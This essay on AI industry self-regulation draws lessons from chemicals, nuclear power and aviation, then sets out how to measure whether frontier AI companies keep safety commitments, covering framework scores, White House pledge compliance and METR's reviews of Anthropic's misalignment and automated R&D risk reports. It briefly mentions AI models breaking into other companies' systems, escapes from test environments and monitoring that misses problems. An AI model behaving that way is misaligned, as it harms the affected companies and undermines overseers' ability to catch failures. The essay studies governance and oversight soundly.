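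From 1989 every member of the main trade association had to adopt Responsible Care, which had ten principles and more than 100 management practices. But companies set their own targets and graded their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody for failing to meet the requirements.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using emissions data that the plants had to report by law. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and type of product.

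Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members. The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but members improved more slowly than non-members in the main comparison. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, this gap was no longer statistically significant. The study is therefore good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, but weaker evidence that it slowed improvement.

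The study's models explained only a small part of the variation in emissions. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported more carefully. The study measured toxic releases, so the programme might still have reduced accidents or helped in other ways.

By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes with a management system and added a security programme that outsiders verified, according to a spokesman quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From the mid-2000s, the association required outside auditors to certify members' management systems. King later wrote that, according to a federal report, the research had helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise" (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

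That is a judgement about the reforms by someone with a stake in them, not a measurement of emissions. Certification shows that a company has a management system and follows it, but the system's targets can still be modest. Responsible Care is strong evidence against letting members grade themselves, but only weak evidence that certification is enough to reduce pollution.

### What happened in nuclear power and aviation

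American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Teams of INPO staff and engineers from other plants visit each plant about every two years and grade it. Chief executives hear one another's grades in private. In his study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

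In the early 1980s, a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010, according to INPO's chief executive, the typical number was zero. Rees's case study had no comparison group, and the federal regulator tightened its rules during the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from peer review.

Besides keeping their colleagues' respect, operators had financial and regulatory reasons to act on the reviews. The plants' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. The regulator can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave its assessments to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of the cases.

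In the late 1990s airlines joined manufacturers, unions and government agencies in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which aimed to cut the risk of fatal accidents by 80% in ten years. The team traced the causes of past crashes, ranked possible fixes by how much they would help, and agreed to adopt dozens of them voluntarily. Since 2007 the research organisation MITRE has pooled flight data and pilots' reports, so airlines can compare themselves with the average without seeing a rival's records.

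The team reported that fatal risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The aviation regulator acknowledges that new aircraft and new regulations contributed. Fatal crashes were also already so rare that a few more or fewer would change the figure noticeably. Pooled data helps only if someone acts on it. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators found 85 earlier close encounters in existing records for the nearby airport.

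### Would these methods work for AI?

| Condition | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Airlines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 130–160 members, many more outside | A few dozen operators | Dozens of airlines | A handful of leading developers |
| Competition | Strong | Weak, as many had regional monopolies | Strong on price, much weaker on safety | Very strong, including from China |
| Shared fear | A bad reputation | One accident could close every plant | A crash frightens all passengers | Uneven |
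| Agreed measure | Emissions | Shutdowns and other plant data | Accidents and flight data | None |
| Outside force | Little at first | A regulator and an insurer | A regulator that takes part | The EU's AI Office; little in the United States |

Frontier AI developers are a small group, which should make it easier to notice who is not contributing. A White House official counted "at least five frontier AI labs" in March 2026 (Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026)). But if there are five, expelling one would leave a fifth of them outside the rules. Reviewers may also be lenient with a company that will soon review them.

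AI changes too fast for a review every two years. Trout and colleagues say the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double six times between reviews, making the tasks 64 times as long. A nuclear reactor changes little in two years, but an AI company would have different products by the next review.

Chinese laboratories are only months behind, according to Just Security, so an American developer can always argue that caution helps China. American reactors had no such rival ready to take their customers if they shut down for repairs. The argument is strongest against limits on capability and weak against sharing jailbreaks or checking an audit, because these delay a model very little. International membership would not solve the problem by itself, because national programmes can differ even under the same name. Chemical associations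 in many countries, for example, did not make Responsible Care a condition of membership, according to *Voluntary Codes*.

AI developers have also not had an accident like Three Mile Island. The break-ins of 2026 embarrassed several companies but gave none of them reason to think that a rival's next accident would close its own business. King and Lenox warn that an industry worried mainly about its reputation can protect itself by changing public opinion instead of fixing the problem. AI companies face the same temptation, so a convener should not accept better poll results as proof of success. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend building crisis coordination into existing industry bodies before a serious failure, and the Frontier Model Forum is an obvious place to start.

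Aviation gives more reason for optimism, because airlines compete fiercely and still pool safety data. They do this partly because passengers blame flying in general after a crash. AI developers could set up a similar neutral pool now, starting with jailbreaks and escapes from test environments, which threaten all of them. Nuclear peer review will be harder to copy without an insurer or regulator that uses the results.

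### Rules for a lasting membership

A coalition needs paid staff, known as a secretariat, to chase late work and remember past decisions. INPO has its own inspectors, and the Forum requires three years of financial support. If a secretariat of five costs $1.5 million a year, six large developers could pay $250,000 each, and civil society groups could join free. Members should commit the money several years ahead, so that a company cannot retaliate for an unwelcome finding by withholding its share.

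Every duty should have a deadline, a responsible person and a result that someone else can check. The aviation team had a number and a year to aim for. Responsible Care told companies to "move at the pace that's right for them", and members improved no faster than other companies. Because AI changes quickly, members should also set a date to review each duty, and it should stay in force until they agree on a replacement.

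A company should have to show that its main controls exist before it can use the coalition's name. Otherwise, careless companies have the most to gain from joining, as polluters may have had in Responsible Care. A company that leaves should give six months' notice and explain its reasons publicly. It should also lose its member benefits but keep protecting other members' secrets. These conditions won't stop a company that is determined to leave, but they prevent it from leaving unnoticed.

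Rival AI companies can review each other. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. A regular programme could add an annual visit to check internal controls and a shorter review whenever a model gains a dangerous new capability. If 20 people spent two weeks at each of six companies, the visits would take 9,600 hours a year, or a little over five full-time posts. The secretariat or an outside auditor should lead the teams so that rivals don't see trade secrets or decide the verdict.

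Expulsion has to be possible, but it should come after a private warning, a public notice and the loss of voting rights. An independent panel should decide, on published grounds and with a right of appeal. This is fairer to the company and reduces the legal risk when rivals exclude a competitor. The coalition should still send urgent safety warnings to a company it has expelled, because that company's models can harm the public too. Expulsion matters only if someone outside the coalition responds to it, such as an insurer that raises the company's premium or a large customer that stops buying. The convener should get a written promise to do so before the first member misses a deadline.

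## Checking whether commitments are kept

A coalition can act on a missed deadline only if somebody notices it. A convener can measure five things, which are listed here from the easiest to measure to the most informative. The example throughout is a promise to hire an external auditor.

| What to measure | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Members signed | A list of signatures | Six companies signed |
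| Promises specific enough to test | The text, and two readers who agree on what would count as keeping it | "Hire an auditor by December 31" passes; "support auditing" fails |
| Promises kept | Published documents, or access to private ones | The auditor's name and contract |
| Behaviour that would not have happened anyway | A record of earlier practice, and similar companies that did not sign | Signers hire their first auditors while similar non-signers do not |
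| Harm avoided | Years of data on accidents and near misses | Fewer dangerous failures than there would have been without audits |

Most reports give only the number of members because a convener can count signatures on the first day without requesting any information. Checking whether members keep their promises takes months and may embarrass the companies that fund the coalition. The older initiatives that MSI Integrity studied in other industries also seldom measured their effects.

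### Are the promises specific enough to test?

Companies that signed the Seoul pledge in 2024 promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published plans. The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, quotations from the plan, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

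Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion.

| Part of the plan | Median score | Score for matching the best company on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
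| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Whole plan | 18% | 54% |

The totals depend on the criteria's weights. The four figures in the last column average 54%, which suggests that the four parts count equally. If governance counted for half and the other three parts for a sixth each, the best achievable total would be 61%.

Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation. The 54% is therefore a fairer target than 100%, because each practice it counts is one that at least one AI company has already committed to. Governance has the most room for quick improvement, because the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero and a company can appoint one without any new science. Setting a limit on acceptable risk is harder, and all twelve companies scored below 25% on it.

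Many plans are hard to check because their wording is vague. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". A company that says it may consider a pause has kept its word whether or not it pauses. California can now fine a large developer that breaks its own published plan, but a vague plan is harder to break. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

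The study scored companies on what they had written down, so a careful company with a short plan would score badly. Companies also got credit for including a commitment, regardless of its quality.

At least one of the scores is out of date, because Anthropic has rewritten the plan that came top. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has complained that the new version abandons a commitment to slow down or stop if Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about the risks, regardless of what rivals do. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes to two thresholds, one for AI that automates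 AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons.

Amodei has a reasonable point, since a rule from 2024 may fit 2026 models badly. But a company can also improve its record by rewriting its promises, without changing what it does. Suppose it makes ten promises and keeps six, for a score of 60%. If it deletes three of the four it broke, it has kept six out of seven, or 86%. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. A convener should therefore score members against the text they first signed and ask them to publish every change with a reason.

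### What companies did about their 2023 promises

The most thorough check of whether companies keep their promises covers the eight commitments made to the Biden White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined all 16 companies that signed. The researchers turned 30 phrases from the text into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company includes its AI systems in its "bug bounty", a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. They looked for answers in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024.

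Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. Two people guessing at random, with the same overall share of yes answers, would have agreed about half the time. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording. The promise to protect children was especially hard to score. Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

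The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Nvidia scored 50%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off date, scored lowest at 13%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Their average score is 17% in the study's summary but 23% in its detailed table, because Palantir has zero in the first and full marks in the second. In both versions, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, by giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

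The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of the companies made no models that produce either and got most or all of their points for it automatically. A company that made only text models started with four of the 30 total points, as many as Apple earned altogether. A convener can avoid this by marking such promises "not applicable" and leaving them out of the average.

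An average also counts every question equally. A company that protects its model weights poorly can make up the lost points by supporting worker training and climate change research, though these do nothing to prevent theft. A convener should publish the scores for the most important promises separately.

### Silence or breach?

A score of zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise. It doesn't show that the company broke it, since only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about what they had done.

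Suppose 20 companies each sign a pledge containing eight promises, making 160 in all. Researchers find public evidence that the companies kept 72 of them, or 45%. The researchers don't know whether the companies kept the other 88.

| Of the 88 promises without public evidence, companies kept | Total kept | Share of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 45% |
| Half | 116 | 72.5% |
| All | 160 | 100% |

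Critics and companies disagree mostly about who has the burden of proof. The same evidence is consistent with a critic's claim that companies kept 45% of their promises and with the companies' reply that nobody has shown a broken one. Critics think companies that took public credit for a promise owe the public some proof. Companies answer that they never agreed to publish details and that some details would help criminals.

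The companies' argument is stronger for some promises than for others. A company has good reason to keep quiet about how it detects spies among its staff. But a bug bounty works only if outsiders know about it, so a company that doesn't mention one probably doesn't have one. Half of the 16 companies scored zero on their promise to reward outside reports of flaws. Still, for each security point, at least one company had published enough to earn it, and Wang and colleagues conclude that others could safely disclose more.

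Public evidence can also make a company look better than it is. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against helping to build biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for those chats in a gap that lasted until April 2026. Outsiders learned of this because Anthropic disclosed it in its August risk report. Anyone who had scored the company on its published safeguards in 2025 would probably have given it full credit. If seven of the 72 promises in the example had a hidden failure like this, and the companies kept none of the other 88, they would have kept 65 of the 160, or 41%.

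An auditor with private access can narrow the range without checking every promise. Suppose the auditor picks 22 of the 88 unknown promises at random and finds that companies kept 11. The best estimate for all 88 is 44 kept, with a 95% margin of error of about 16. Adding the 72 gives a total of 100 to 132 kept promises, or roughly 63% to 83%. The auditor could publish that result without revealing any company's security arrangements.

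Asking the companies takes even less effort. A year after the first signings, a reporter for MIT Technology Review wrote to the seven original signers, and six answered. Wang and colleagues propose a standard report six months after signing, in which each company explains what it did about each promise and which of those actions it would not have taken without the promise. They praise Anthropic for a web page that matches its commitments to its actions, though such a page gives the company's own view. A company's account can also leave out details needed to check it. Salesforce, for instance, counted its bug bounty towards the pledge without saying whether the scheme covered its AI systems.

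### What METR's reviews added

METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but described this as their best guess.

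Their main reason was that the models had limited capabilities. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

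Someone who read only Anthropic's public report would have known the rating but might have trusted the monitoring too much. The reason for the agreement also matters, because limited capability will stop being reassuring as models improve.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning but not check it against the company's records. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication. The veto is still a weakness, because the public may never hear of a review that a company blocks.

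In November METR published work based on much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

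With greater access, METR could reach a better-informed judgement, but readers had to take more of it on trust. A reviewer's record helps readers decide whether to trust its judgement. METR had publicly disagreed with Anthropic before, concluding in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR's list of what it could not discuss also helps readers decide, and a convener should require such a list from every outside reviewer.

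These reviews also show why a coalition needs to check quality as well as completion. A company that promises to publish a risk report can keep that promise by publishing a poor one.

### The problem of finding a comparison group

If all six signers of the White House accord have auditors in January 2027, the companies may have hired them because of the accord, or because their models had broken into other companies' systems the previous summer. To measure the accord's effect, a researcher would need to know what the same companies would have done without it.

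Comparing groups of companies can easily mislead. Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. But the members were also some of the largest developers, with the most staff to write public documents. Most of them also got a point for being members, because one question was whether a company belonged to a body that shares information about risks. The seven companies that signed the White House commitments first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the promises better.

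Comparing how much signers and similar non-signers changed gives a better estimate of a pledge's effect. Suppose signers had four out of ten recommended controls before the pledge and seven a year later, while non-signers went from five to seven. The signers gained three controls and the non-signers gained two, so the pledge might explain one of the three. This works only if both groups would have improved at the same rate without the pledge. The convener also has to record what companies are doing before they sign, because they will later have a reason to understate where they started.

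The accord's obvious non-signers, Microsoft and Amazon, are too few for a reliable comparison. Even if they improved least of the eight companies, there would be a 1 in 28 chance (about 4%) of that happening by luck, since there are 28 ways to choose two companies out of eight. Any less extreme result could easily be chance. Both companies also signed the EU's code of practice, which already requires outside evaluation of the most advanced models in most cases.

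Meta and Nvidia may be better test cases for the accord than OpenAI or Anthropic. They signed it but are not on the list of companies that signed the EU code, so they had one less reason to seek outside checks. If they hire auditors and give them real access, the accord is more likely to have contributed, though other pressures could still explain the change.

Researchers can also compare the practices the accord covers with those it doesn't, within one company. The accord covers auditors and board committees but does not require a company to publish audits. If its signers improve only where they made promises, the accord probably had an effect. However, they may have made those improvements by taking staff away from other safety work, and the improvements would then overstate the accord's benefit.

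A coalition of several hundred deployers could get much better evidence of whether audits work. If it can afford to audit only half of its members in the first year, it can choose them by lottery and compare the two halves before auditing the rest. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat used a similar design. A handful of frontier developers is too small a group for this, and a serious accident at one would probably lead all of them to change their behaviour, audited or not.

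### Did the coalition prevent harm?

Catastrophes are rare, so a period without one is weak evidence that a framework is working. Suppose serious AI accidents happen once every five years on average, and a framework halves that rate. The chance of two years without an accident would rise from 67% to 82%, so two such years would be likely with or without the framework.

Smaller incidents are more common and provide more data, but the number of reports can be misleading. If a framework encourages honest reporting, the count may rise even as companies become safer. For example, if companies reported 20 of their 100 incidents last year and 40 of their 80 this year, reports would have doubled even though incidents fell by a fifth.

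A convener can reduce this problem by tracking incidents that are hard to hide, such as break-ins that the victims discover themselves. It can also measure how long companies take to notice a failure, or how often their monitoring misses a planted test failure. These measures can show within months whether a coalition's members have become better at catching problems, though they don't prove that the coalition has prevented a disaster.

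### Judging the White House accord in early 2027

The accord has six signers and five dated commitments, which makes 30 entries, few enough for one person to track. Each entry should be marked as publicly shown to be kept, privately confirmed by a named outsider, lacking evidence, or shown to be broken. Keeping the last two marks separate avoids treating a signer's silence as a breach.

After December 31:

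- **Auditor:** Has the company named its auditor and disclosed any other work the firm does for it? When is the first report due, and who will read it?
- **Internal team:** Who leads it, and does that person report to someone other than the head of the team that builds the models? Can the team delay a release?
- **Roadmap:** Does it give dates and results that an outsider could check, or only subjects the company will study?

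After January 31:

- **Minimum standards:** Has the company published them, or at least let an outsider compare them with those of the other five? Do they include a level of risk at which the company would stop?
- **Board committee:** Has it met, who on it is independent of management, and did it hear directly from the auditor? The companies promised only to "aim" for a meeting by this date, so a late one would not strictly break the promise.

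The company should also explain, for each entry, what it does now that it did not do before September 29, 2026. If all 30 entries are complete but nobody can name a change, the companies will have kept their promises without becoming safer. Anyone using this checklist should repeat it in the summer of 2027, when an auditor hired in December will have had about six months to examine the company.
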